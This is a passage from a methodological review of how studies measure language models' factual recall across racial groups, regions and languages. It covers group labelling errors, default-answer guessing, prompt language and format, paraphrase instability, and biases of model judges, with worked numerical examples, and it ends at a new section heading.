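Few studies have measured how well models recall facts about people of different races, and nearly all of them cover authors or academics. Rhue and colleagues tested the same models on several lists of notable people to study gender, but no one seems to have done the same for race. Questions about racial statistics, such as those in Fact-or-Fair, don't measure this kind of recall because they don't ask about individuals.

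*Measuring biases in AI-generated co-authorship networks* (2025), the closest work on academics, compares the coauthors that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B name for computer scientists with those listed in the bibliographic databases DBLP and Google Scholar. The models were more accurate for researchers with Asian or White names, especially among less prominent researchers. They also named too many Asian and White coauthors. Accuracy did not differ significantly by gender.

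Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) followed this up in *Remembering Unequally* by testing the effect of citations, but not race, across 1,596 researchers from ten disciplines and eight world regions. Half the researchers came from the most cited quarter of their group and half from the least cited. The score was the share of a researcher's real coauthors whose surnames appeared in the model's answer. With the database OpenAlex as the reference, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for the highly cited researchers and 0.35 for the others. An ethnic gap in this kind of task could therefore arise from differences in citations alone, although the earlier study found the gap mainly among researchers with little visibility.

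The scoring deserves as much attention as the result. Kalhor and Mashhadi accepted a surname if it was similar enough to the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1, so as to allow for spelling variants. Their main results use a threshold of 0.6, but they also report stricter ones:

| Similarity required | Highly cited | Less cited | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
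| 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 3.3 |

Stricter matching shrinks the gap but increases the ratio, so Kalhor and Mashhadi could have reported a smaller or a larger disparity from the same answers.

The threshold matters even more for comparisons by ethnicity. "Wang" and "Yang" differ in one of four letters, so their similarity is 0.75 and the main threshold treats them as a match. Common short surnames are also easy to guess. A model with no information about a Chinese researcher except the name can list Wang, Li, Zhang and Chen and will often get some of them right. Kalhor and Mashhadi cite the earlier study in support of their threshold, so that study probably matched names in a similar way, and part of the advantage it found for Asian researchers may come from the matching.

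They also left out answers in which the model declined or gave a list with no support in the databases. This seems to have removed more of the less cited researchers than highly cited ones, at least for one model. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.49 for the highly cited, 0.32 for the others and 0.44 overall, so about 70% of the remaining researchers must have been highly cited, although the study started with equal numbers of each. Counting the missing answers as failures would have widened the gap between the two groups.

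Other studies ask models to recommend scholars or papers. These questions have no single correct answer, so they measure whose names come up rather than how accurately a model recalls facts about them. Their results conflict. *Whose Name Comes Up?* audited six open models by asking them to name physicists, and found too few Asian scientists and too many White ones. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no significant difference from the real distribution by gender or race, and two of its three models named slightly fewer White authors than expected. The studies differ in their models, tasks and reference data, any of which could explain the disagreement.

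Together with the results on quotations, this gives some reason to suspect that models recall White people more accurately than Black people of similar fame. There is much less evidence on other groups, other occupations or countries outside the English-speaking world.

### Where the labels come from

Evidence is lacking partly because researchers often don't know the race of the people they ask about. The best source is people's own reports. Voter files in Florida and North Carolina include these, for example, but such records rarely help with a list of authors or scientists from around the world.

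Wikidata is the usual alternative. It works fairly well for gender, which it records for 80.28% of the people it covers, but Kronk found an ethnicity for only 1.20%. Ethnicity data is also scarce in benchmarks. Kraft and colleagues found 6,027 gender entries and 103 ethnicity entries in HotpotQA, a large set of questions based on Wikipedia.

The few people with a recorded ethnicity are also unlikely to be typical. Kronk's analysis suggests that whether Wikidata records someone's ethnicity depends on what that ethnicity is. The most common entry is African American, at 22.4%, while Euro-American accounts for 12.8%. The skew is more extreme for sexual orientation. Only 0.234% of people have an entry, and 75.5% of those entries are not heterosexual, evidently because editors tend to record orientation when they find it noteworthy. A researcher who compared Black and White people using only Wikidata's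 labels would have an unrepresentative sample of White people. The categories are also uncertain, and the review *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) notes that race and ethnicity are hard to separate from culture.

The third option is to infer the group from the name. This can be quite accurate for gender. *Women, artificial intelligence, and key positions in collaboration networks* (2022) checked its labels for 1,000 researchers and found them correct for 94% of women and 98% of men, after excluding unisex and unknown names. Race is harder to infer. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared inferred labels with voters' self-reported race. Language models were right up to 84.7% of the time, versus 68.2% for the standard method, which combines surnames with places of residence.

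Berman and colleagues combined two of these sources. They used Wikidata where it had an entry and otherwise asked two language models, keeping only the authors for whom the models' answers matched. A manual check of 200 of the remaining authors found errors for 1%. Models' answers probably match more often for well-known people, so requiring a match may have removed some of the obscure authors.

### How wrong labels change a gap

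If labelling errors have nothing to do with how well the model knows a person, they make the gap look smaller, because each group then contains some members of the other:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the shares of each labelled group who belong to the other group. In a sample of 750 men and 250 women, if the labels are correct for 98% of the men and 94% of the women, fifteen men are labelled as women and fifteen women as men. So 6% of the "women" are men and 2% of the "men" are women. If true recall is 75% for men and 55% for women, the true gap of 20 points is measured as 20 × 0.92, or 18.4 points, which is a tolerable error.

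With labels that are 84.7% accurate and two equally large groups, the 20-point gap shrinks to 13.9 points. It shrinks much further when one group is small. Suppose that 50 people in a list of 1,000 belong to a minority:

- Minority members with the right label: 50 × 0.847 = 42
- Majority members with the minority label: 950 × 0.153 = 145
- Share of the "minority" who really belong to it: 42 / 187 = 22%

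More than three quarters of the people labelled as minority belong to the majority, and the measured gap is only 4.3 points. A researcher could reasonably but wrongly conclude from this that the model treats the groups almost equally. The published accuracy of a labelling method is therefore not enough to judge it by, because how much its errors distort the measured gap also depends on the groups' sizes.

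Labelling errors that depend on fame can create an apparent racial gap in recall where none exists. For example, a model might recall 90% of famous authors and 40% of obscure ones. In a sample of 100 Black and 100 White authors, with half of each group famous, its recall would be 65% for both groups. If the labelling software mislabelled half of the obscure Black authors as White and labelled everyone else correctly, the model would recall 73% of the 75 authors labelled Black, 50 of whom are famous, and 60% of the 125 labelled White. It would appear to favour Black authors by 13 points, entirely because of the labels.

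Software that infers race from names alone will mostly identify Black Americans with distinctive names and misclassify many other Black Americans as White. That may be acceptable in a study of how models respond to names, but not in one of how accurately they recall facts about people. In either case, researchers should check a random sample of labels by hand, separately for each group and for famous and obscure people, and use the error rates they find to recalculate the gap.

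## Wording the question: language, format and the model's default answers

After choosing facts and assigning them to groups, researchers have to turn each fact into a prompt. The wording influences which default answers a model gives when it doesn't know the fact. As with national statistics, these defaults can make a model seem to know more about some places than it does. For instance, if it names a large, famous city whenever it doesn't know where someone was born, it will sometimes be right, but only for people born in that city.

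### How BERT scored by guessing

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, gave the first clear demonstration of this. They suspected that the LAMA probe, the fill-in-the-blank test from 2019, rewarded guessing because so many of its facts shared the same few answers. They built a second set from Wikidata, called WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations, but with each answer to a relation correct equally often. They then gave both sets to BERT-large. Averaged over the relations, the results were as follows:

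| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts for which BERT-large gave one of its own five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Facts BERT-large got right | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT-large kept giving the same few answers on WIKI-UNI, and its accuracy fell by almost half. Correct answers would have been far more varied. Accuracy may have fallen partly because a balanced set has to include many places that are rarely the answer in an unbalanced one, and facts about those places are probably more obscure. But obscurity alone wouldn't explain why the model's answers to two such different sets were so alike.

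The researchers also measured the model's default answers directly by hiding the subject, leaving "___ was born in ___", and recording what the model predicted for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with the ones it made when the subject was included.

A model's default answers also make it risky to choose a wording by its accuracy. For facts about where people worked, LAMA's hand-written prompt "x used to work in y" got 11.0% of the answers right, while "x was born in y" got 40.3%. The second prompt is about birthplace, but its default answers happened to match LAMA's correct ones more often.

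Adding ten worked examples to each prompt raised BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give, such as a city. They hardly helped it choose the right city, because the correct answer's rank among answers of the same kind fell about as often as it rose.

### A regional gap made of defaults

Suppose a benchmark asks which country a town is in, for 100 towns in Europe and 100 in Africa. Forty of the European towns are in France, while the African towns are spread evenly over 20 countries. A program that always answered "France" would score 40% for Europe and 0% for Africa. Now take a model that knows 30% of the towns in each region, and says "France" whenever it doesn't know:

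- Europe: 30 + 0.40 × 70 = 58%
- Africa: 30 + 0 × 70 = 30%

The gap is 28 points, although the model knows the two regions equally well.

One remedy is to balance the answers, as Cao and colleagues did. If the European towns were also spread evenly over 20 countries, the model would score 33.5% for Europe, and the gap would shrink to 3.5 points. However, the balanced questions may no longer resemble what people ask.

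The other remedy is to keep the questions and correct the scores with the formula used for guessing on multiple-choice tests, replacing the share that random guessing would get right with the share that the default answer alone would get right. For Europe this gives (0.58 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.30, the same as for Africa. Subtracting the 40 points would give 18% for Europe and wrongly put Africa ahead, because it would also remove the French towns that the model would have got right without a default answer.

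The correction assumes that the model has learned the locations of French towns no better than those of other European towns. If it had learned only the French ones and defaulted to "France" for the rest, it would answer "France" every time and get the same score as a model that had learned none. To find the default, researchers could ask about invented towns and see which country the model names most often.

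### Answers that follow the language of the prompt

A model's default answers may also depend on the language of the question. Munis and colleagues built FIBER to measure this. It covers 16 topics, from capital cities to chemical symbols, with 14,281 prompts in English, Italian and Turkish. Each question has one correct answer in half of the topics and can have several in the other half, as with a country's neighbours. They tested four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

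For each prompt, a program ranked possible answers by the probability the model assigned to them as the next words, rather than having the model write its own answer. These were all the answers that were correct for any subject in the topic. The program added up the logarithms of the probabilities of a name's parts, so names with many parts tended to rank lower, whether or not they were correct.

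For 13 of the topics, the researchers listed the answers associated with Italy and with Turkey. For the locations of sites, the Italian list contains Italy, Rome, Venice, Turin, Bologna, Bari, Sicily and Sardinia, and the Turkish list contains Turkey, Ankara and Istanbul. The bias score is the share of the list that appears among the model's top ten answers, averaged over the subjects in the topic:

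bias score = listed answers in the top ten / all listed answers

The listed answers are supposed to be wrong for the subject. If a model is asked in Italian where a site in Peru is, and both Italy and Rome are in its top ten, the score for that question is 2/8, or 0.25.

A model can get a high bias score while answering correctly. Suppose a user asks in Italian for the capital of France, and the model ranks Paris first and Rome eighth. The user would see only "Paris", but Rome would still count towards the bias score. FIBER therefore measures bias in how a model ranks possible answers, which may or may not lead to wrong answers. Munis and colleagues suggest extending the test to free text to see what the models would write.

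The cut-off of ten also affects the score. FIBER asks about the capitals of 58 countries, so a random ranking would put Rome in the top ten about 17% of the time. In a topic with 200 possible answers, any given answer would land there by chance only 5% of the time. A larger cut-off can raise the score but never lower it, and the score reaches 1 once the cut-off includes every answer. A cut-off of one would be closest to what users see, but a list of eight answers could then score at most 0.125.

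Differences in list length can create a difference in scores between languages. Suppose a model always puts the country and its most famous city in the top ten, in both Italian and Turkish. For the locations of sites, it would score 2/8 (0.25) in Italian and 2/3 (0.67) in Turkish. Munis and colleagues report that bias was higher in Turkish than in Italian for 83% of topics, but the average scores were close (0.333 and 0.312), and unequal lists could easily produce a difference of that size.

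The score also has no baseline. The researchers left English out of the bias calculation because it belongs to no single country. That is a good reason not to list "English" answers, but the English prompts could still have served as a baseline for the other two lists. Rome is a famous capital and may well rank high in any language. If it were in the top ten for 90% of the Italian prompts and 80% of the English ones, only 10 percentage points would be due to the use of Italian. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of a bias score comes from the prompt's language and how much from the fame of the listed answers.

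### Where the 31% comes from

The main result in FIBER's abstract is that 31% of topics have a bias score above 0.5. That could be 4 of 13 topics or 5 of 16, but neither quite fits the detailed results. Four topics score between 0.86 and 0.93: capital cities, official languages, the original languages of books, and the languages that multilingual celebrities speak. The others score between 0.02 and 0.52.

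A topic that scores 0.52 is above the threshold, so at least five of the 13 topics tested for bias should count, which is 38%. Five out of 16 is 31%, but that total includes three topics that were not tested for bias (two about chemical elements and one about the makers of products). Four out of 13 is also 31%, but that leaves out the topic at 0.52.

The 83% for Turkish raises a similar question, because no whole number of topics out of 13 gives that figure. Ten would be 77% and eleven would be 85%. Ten out of 12 is 83%, so one topic may have been left out of the comparison, perhaps because of a tie. Munis and colleagues repeat both percentages in the abstract published with the final conference version in May 2026.

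It would be safer to report that four of the 13 topics scored 0.86 or more and no other topic scored above 0.52, because this doesn't depend on which side of a threshold one topic falls. Three of those four topics ask for the name of a language. The Italian list for these topics presumably contains little besides "Italian", which is a plausible answer to many such questions and is likely to reach the top ten because there are relatively few other possible answers.

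### Whether it helps to ask in the local language

The results on news events by Almeida and colleagues gave little sign that a model knows more about a country when asked in its language, such as about Poland in Polish. Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They chose 2,079 deceased public figures, such as writers and politicians, who had used one of nine languages. To keep fame roughly equal, they matched the nine groups by the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about each person. They then asked twelve open models about every person in all nine languages.

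Asking about people in their own language did not reliably improve scores. Arabic produced the lowest scores, and questions about Arabic speakers scored considerably higher in English or German than in Arabic. Italian produced the highest scores for birthplaces, wherever the person came from. The language of the question accounted for about 63% of the variation in scores for birthplace and 91% for occupation.

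Some of the differences between languages may come from the wording of the prompts or the scoring method. Each prompt had only one translation per language, so Italian may have done well because its wording suited the models. For occupations, the score came from a program that rates how similar two texts are, and it may give higher scores in some languages than in others. Using several wordings per language would help to separate these effects.

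These models had 7 to 16 billion parameters, and larger ones behave differently. In November 2026, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, published a collection of over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams and licence tests. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English, so the researchers could compare a model's answers to the same question in two languages. They also sorted the questions by type. Some concern local knowledge that is hard to find in English, such as traditional instruments and dishes, and others have the same answer everywhere, as in mathematics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

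| Model | Local knowledge, original language | Local knowledge, English | Same answer everywhere, original language | Same answer everywhere, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.2 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 35.4 | 37.5 | 53.8 |

The three leading models scored 6 to 12 points higher in the original language than in translation on local knowledge, and 1 to 6 points higher on questions with the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics. The second advantage probably comes from flaws in the translations, since those questions don't depend on local knowledge. Subtracting it from the first leaves about 5 or 6 points for each model. Even this may be slightly too high, because local terms, such as the names of regional dishes, are harder to translate than equations.

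Llama 3.1 8B did better in English on both kinds of question, as did nearly all the open models on average. It scored 29.5% on local knowledge in the original languages, close to the 25% that guessing would produce. The models had to reply with the letter of an option. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that this tests the ability to follow instructions as well as knowledge, which may have hurt the weaker models most.

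An English-only benchmark would therefore underestimate how well the leading models answer questions about non-English-speaking places in the local languages, and overestimate how well a small model does. FIBER's results for small models may not hold for large ones.

The writing system may explain part of the difference between languages. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports 13% lower accuracy when the question is written in a different script from that of the fact's original language, as with an English question about a Serbian monastery. This was partly because the models failed to connect the two spellings of a name. Teaching them to consider alternative spellings while reasoning reduced the gap considerably.

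### Questions on which countries disagree

When countries dispute a fact, a model may answer differently in each country's language because it learned from different texts in each. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, collected 251 disputed territories from Wikipedia and asked models, in the claimants' languages and in English, which claimant each territory belonged to. For 161 territories, their data lists a single country in control. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, named the controlling country 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% when asked in the other claimants' languages.

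The researchers report this as a relative difference:

(76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2 = 22%

(The reported figure is 21.6%, presumably calculated from unrounded numbers.) A model that gave the same answer to a question in every language would score 0. Using consistency as the standard for no bias has the advantage that nobody has to decide who is right.

But a model can give the same answer in different languages and still favor one side. GPT-4 answered "Israel" for the Golan Heights in both Hebrew and Arabic, although most countries regard the territory as Syrian. It did mention Syria's claim. For Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, each time noting the territory's international status.

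Ambiguous wording is part of the problem. Asking whether Crimea is "a territory of" Russia could mean asking who controls it or who owns it under international law, but GPT-4 was instructed to choose one country. Separate questions about control and legal status would each have a clearer answer. The name used for a place can also favour one side. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), for example, includes a dispute over islets called Dokdo in Korea and Takeshima in Japan.

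Small additions to the prompt also changed the result. When GPT-4 had to begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper", the relative difference between languages fell to 10.2%. When it had to answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using, the difference rose to 33.8%.

Newer models show a similar pattern for disputed inventions. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about 21 inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. Alexander Popov, whom Russians credit with inventing the radio, appeared in 85% of the answers in Russian and 48% of those in other languages. The Wright brothers appeared in 98% or 99% of answers about the aeroplane in any language. Their Brazilian rival, Alberto Santos-Dumont, appeared in 81% of the answers in Portuguese and 66% of the others.

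These percentages measure how often the model mentioned a person, whether or not it credited them with the invention. Only 4.6% of answers presented one claimant as the inventor without mentioning a rival or a dispute. The languages differ mostly in how complete the account is, which is a milder problem than giving a different answer in each language.

The form of the question also had a large effect. Of the answers to open questions ("Who invented the radio?"), 11.2% left out every rival, compared with 3.1% when the question named two candidates. After Guey and colleagues adjusted for factors such as answer length, the odds of a claimant being mentioned were 1.8 times as high in that person's associated language as in others, and three times as high for open questions alone. A benchmark that names the candidates can therefore miss much of the effect of language, because its questions supply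 names the model might have left out.

### Completing a sentence, answering a question or choosing an option

Format can change a comparison between languages even when the facts are undisputed. FIBER contains each fact both as an unfinished sentence and as a question. Munis and colleagues scored the rankings from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the correct answers were closer to the top. For facts with one correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored as follows:

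| Language | Completing a sentence | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.559 | 0.424 |
| Turkish | 0.477 | 0.442 |
| Italian | 0.386 | 0.271 |

The model does much better in English than in Turkish when it completes sentences, but slightly worse when it answers questions. A study that used only one format could have reported either language as better, depending on which format it chose.

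FIBER also seems to contain an extreme case of default answers. Some of its prompts have numerical answers, such as how many official languages a country has. On these prompts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.357 and Gemma-3-4B scored 0.502 in all three languages and both formats. These uniform scores suggest that each model ranked the possible numbers in the same order whatever the question, though an error in the scoring program could have the same effect. Gemma-3-4B scored best on these prompts but was the worst at naming the actual answers, so its default order probably matched the data by chance.

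Multiple-choice questions limit a model's default answers to the options listed, so the wrong options affect how hard the question is. If a question about a town in Benin offers France, Germany and Japan as the alternatives, a model may reject all three because the town's name sounds African. If the alternatives are Togo, Ghana and Niger, it needs more specific knowledge. A regional comparison therefore needs wrong options that are equally plausible for every region.

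Results also depend on how a program reads the model's choice. It can ask for the letter of an option or compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each option. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found systematic differences between the two methods, and which one worked better depended on the task. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that comparing probabilities penalises a model whose training text used different words from the benchmark's. A model trained mostly on text that uses "Ivory Coast", for example, may give a low probability to "Côte d'Ivoire". The paper proposes trying several phrasings of every option, right and wrong, and comparing the most probable phrasing of each.

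When the prompt includes a document, the wording can determine whether the test measures recall. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on questions where the document conflicted with what they had learned in training. One 32-billion-parameter model answered from memory 2.1% of the time with an ordinary question-and-answer format and 95.2% with another template.

### How much a paraphrase changes

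Rewording a question without changing its meaning usually has little effect on overall accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen models' answers to the original questions and to several paraphrases. On SimpleQA, an earlier version of SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right and averaged 37.4% across the different wordings.

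Individual answers were much less stable. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same benchmark fell by only about 2 points, but for 21.8% of the questions, its most common result across the paraphrases (correct, incorrect or declined) differed from its result on the original. Some of these changes must have been between incorrect and declined answers, since it was right less than 10% of the time on both the originals and the paraphrases.

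In a large benchmark, such changes mostly cancel out, but in a small group of questions they may not. Suppose a paraphrase switches 20% of the answers between right and wrong, with both directions equally likely. Accuracy would typically change by about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 questions, but by about 8 points with 30, which is roughly how many Almeida and colleagues had about Papua New Guinea before 2023. Rephrasing the questions could therefore change a country's rank.

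Asking every question in several ways reduces this problem, but researchers then have to decide what counts as knowing the fact. Faghih and colleagues report both the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording and the share that it gets right in all of them. The choice can greatly affect a gap between groups. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about region X in any one wording and a 60% chance for region Y, and each question has three wordings. If the results for the three wordings were independent, the scores would be:

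| Counts as known if the model is right in | Region X | Region Y | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, chosen at random | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |
| At least one of three wordings | 99.9% | 93.6% | 6.3 |
| All three wordings | 72.9% | 21.6% | 51.3 |

A model's actual answers to paraphrases are far from independent, so the differences would be smaller in practice. Whether the model is right on at least one wording is the better measure of whether it stores the fact, though with enough attempts, default answers will also sometimes be correct by chance. The average accuracy over all wordings is closer to what users experience, because most people ask a question only once.

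## Scoring the answers: matches, model judges and refusals

Researchers need a rule for deciding whether a model's answer is correct. The strictest rule accepts only an answer identical to the reference. Looser rules accept any name on a list, any number within a set range, or anything a second language model judges to mean the same. All of these rules misclassify some answers, and a rule that rejects more correct answers about one region than about another produces a gap in scores even if the model knows both regions equally well.

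### Exact matches and lists of names

Exact match is reliable when an answer can take only one form, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used a program to extract the letter from a model's reply. In 98.1% of cases, human reviewers agreed with the program about whether the chosen option was right.

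Names are harder to match, especially names from other scripts. *A survey of methods to ease the development of highly multilingual text* (2014) lists "Chruschtschow", "Chrusjtjov" and "Hruščov" among the spellings of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's name. *Design Challenges in Named Entity Transliteration* (2018) notes that many names have several correct transliterations. When the questions are in English, this hardly affects people called Smith or Johnson, but it can affect many people with Arabic, Russian or Hindi names. Suppose a model recalls 80% of the people in each of two groups, but spells a quarter of the correct names in the second group differently from the reference. Exact match would give scores of 80% and 60%.

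A list of accepted names solves this only if it contains the right variants. Wikidata, an obvious source for such lists, stores alternative names separately for each language and does not link an entry in one language to its counterpart in another. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) describes a dataset that, for this reason, paired Marathi and English names that belonged to the same person but were not the same name. So even a long list may lack the spelling that a model is most likely to give. The lists can also be uneven across languages. Yeom and colleagues had trivia questions in six languages but alternative answers only in English, so a scoring program that used those answers would have been stricter in the other five.

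Researchers can test a list of accepted answers by asking people who know the names to write down the correct answers, then counting how many of these the list rejects for each group. Accepting any similar spelling is riskier because it also lets in wrong names, as happens with short Chinese surnames.

### How close a number has to be

Researchers usually accept a range of numerical answers, though Moayeri and colleagues scored the size of the error instead. The original SimpleQA required an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, so 8,333 was wrong when the reference was 8,282 United Nations volunteers. Haas and colleagues gave each question its own range. Counts up to 50 must be exact, quantities from 51 to about 10,000 can be off by roughly 1%, and larger ones can be off by roughly 5%. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same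 1,073 questions.

Ranges like these can favour large places. For a town of 9,000 people, the model's answer must be within about 90 of the reference, but for a town of 11,000 it can be off by about 550. A flat percentage also favours some places. For longitude, 1% allows an error of more than 100 kilometres in Tokyo but only about 200 metres in Accra, which is close to the Greenwich meridian. Haas and colleagues seem to have avoided this problem for at least some coordinates, since their range for Lilongwe is much narrower than 1%.

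They also removed numerical questions when the sources differed by more than 5%. That is sensible for a general benchmark, but official figures may well be less consistent for poorer countries, and the rule would then remove more questions about those countries. A regional comparison should report how many questions the rule removed from each region.

### How a model judge works

A model judge can accept correct answers that are missing from a list of accepted answers. Its prompt contains instructions, the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer. The judge in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) writes out its reasoning and ends with a set phrase stating whether the answer is true or false. A program then extracts this phrase.

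The judge's instructions settle many borderline cases. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tell their judge to accept "Hyong Won Chong" for "Hyung Won Chung", which solves some of the spelling problem. But instructions can conflict. In examples from the same prompt, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28.

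Answers are also often less specific than the reference. Suppose the reference gives someone's birthplace as the Nigerian city of Zaria, and the model answers "Kaduna State", where Zaria is. Under the SimpleQA definitions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), this counts as a declined answer, because it neither contradicts the reference nor fully gives it. *AA-Omniscience* has a separate grade for partially correct answers. The instructions in *Cortex* could justify either "incorrect", which covers incomplete answers, or "not attempted", which covers vague ones. If a model tends to name the city for Americans but only the state for Nigerians, the regional gap will depend on which of these rules the researchers use.

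The judge's own knowledge also affects the scores. If the reference answer is "Kaduna State" and the model answers "Zaria", the judge needs to have learned that Zaria is in Kaduna State. It has almost certainly learned that Chicago is in Illinois. A judge with the same knowledge gaps as the model it is marking could therefore reject more correct answers about Africa. Giving the city, state and country in every reference answer would largely prevent this.

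Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, list twelve other possible biases in model judges, such as favouring longer answers, answers with invented citations, or answers the judge itself wrote. They mostly tested judges that chose between two answers, and these biases probably matter less when the judge only compares a short answer with a reference.

### How often judges agree with people

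Judges do well on short answers in English. Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that their judge had graded and disagreed with only two of the grades. The judge did less well in another check from the same study, in which a new person answered 1,000 of the questions. It marked 56 of the answers wrong, but 15 of those were right. The judge therefore rejected few correct answers overall, but more than a quarter of its rejections were mistaken.

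Two studies from October 2026 tested judges in several languages. In the first, Sok and colleagues checked 200 answers in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. Their judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the human labels on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it rejected a correct answer. Five of these answers gave only the year when the reference was a full date, and one rounded 114,194 to 114,000. In two cases, the judge apparently required an answer to include every name on the list of alternatives. Agreement ranged from 90% in English to 98% in Japanese, but with 50 answers per language, the difference is only four answers.

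Yeom and colleagues found larger differences with a smaller judge, M-Prometheus-14B. The models had to answer questions about history, geography, culture and celebrities in a particular language. The table compares the share of answers that the judge accepted with the share that human reviewers accepted:

| Language requested for the answer | Judge's share minus reviewers' share (points) |
|---|---|
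| English | 0.0 |
| Korean | 0.0 |
| Japanese | −1.9 |
| French | −7.5 |
| Chinese | −11.3 |
| Hindi | −14.0 |

There were only about 50 answers per language, so each figure could be off by about 10 points. But without the human check, a study could easily have reported a deficit in Hindi that came from the judge.

On multiple-choice questions, the same judge was far too lenient, accepting 66.0% of the answers while the reviewers accepted 37.9%. The judge scored models 3.8 points higher on English questions than on Hindi ones. Exact match on the chosen option gave a gap of 19.8 points, though faulty translations account for some of that. The judge accepted about 96% of the answers that reviewers marked right and 47% of those they marked wrong. If these rates had been the same in both languages, the judge's scores would have shown a gap of about 10 points, so it was probably more lenient with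 answers to the Hindi questions.

Researchers therefore can't assume that a judge's mistakes go in one direction. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60–65% of the three best small judges' errors on reasoning tasks came from accepting wrong answers.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) isolated the effect of language by showing five model judges only correct answers, with the same content in every language. On reading-comprehension questions in eleven languages, GPT-4o accepted 92.0% of the answers and Llama 3.3 accepted 79.0%. Agreement across languages, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect), was only 0.37 for GPT-4o's verdicts and 0.14 for GPT-3.5's.

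These values make the judges look less consistent than they are, because kappa excludes the agreement expected by chance, which is high when a judge accepts nearly every answer. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers, so a kappa of 0.14 implies that its verdicts on the same answer in two languages matched about 96% of the time. For comparing groups, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts in each language is more useful than kappa. Still, Fu and Liu found that consistency was weakest in languages with little training text, such as Telugu. They suggest a majority vote among three judges. On the passage questions, the vote was much more consistent than the worst of the three judges, but slightly less consistent than the best.

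Most of the other evidence concerns different tasks. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that model judges mostly agreed with people more than 85% of the time about whether a model had complied with a request, but notably less often in Igbo. In safety tests, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found discrepancies of more than 5% between judges and people in six of ten languages. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement on Korean legal questions and found that judges tended to reject answers more specific than the reference.

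Researchers don't always check model judges. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mention them. Only 33 used them to evaluate answers in multilingual settings or in languages with little available text, and most of those relied on a single judge.

### What a stricter judge does to a gap

Suppose that a model answers 80% of the questions correctly for each of two regions. The judge never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 5% of the correct answers about region A and 15% of those about region B:

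- Region A: 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%
- Region B: 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%

The study would report an 8-point gap where none exists. The judge's overall agreement with people would not reveal the problem. The judge is right about 96% of the answers for region A and 88% for region B, and the average of 92% is almost the same as in the study by Sok and colleagues.

If the judge also accepts some wrong answers, the general formula is:

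measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Here *a* is the true accuracy, *r* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A lenient judge can hide a gap. With true accuracies of 80% and 60%, a judge that accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones would report 86% and 72%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. Researchers who have estimated *r* and *f* for each group can solve the formula for *a*:

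*a* = (measured accuracy − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

### Correct, wrong or declined

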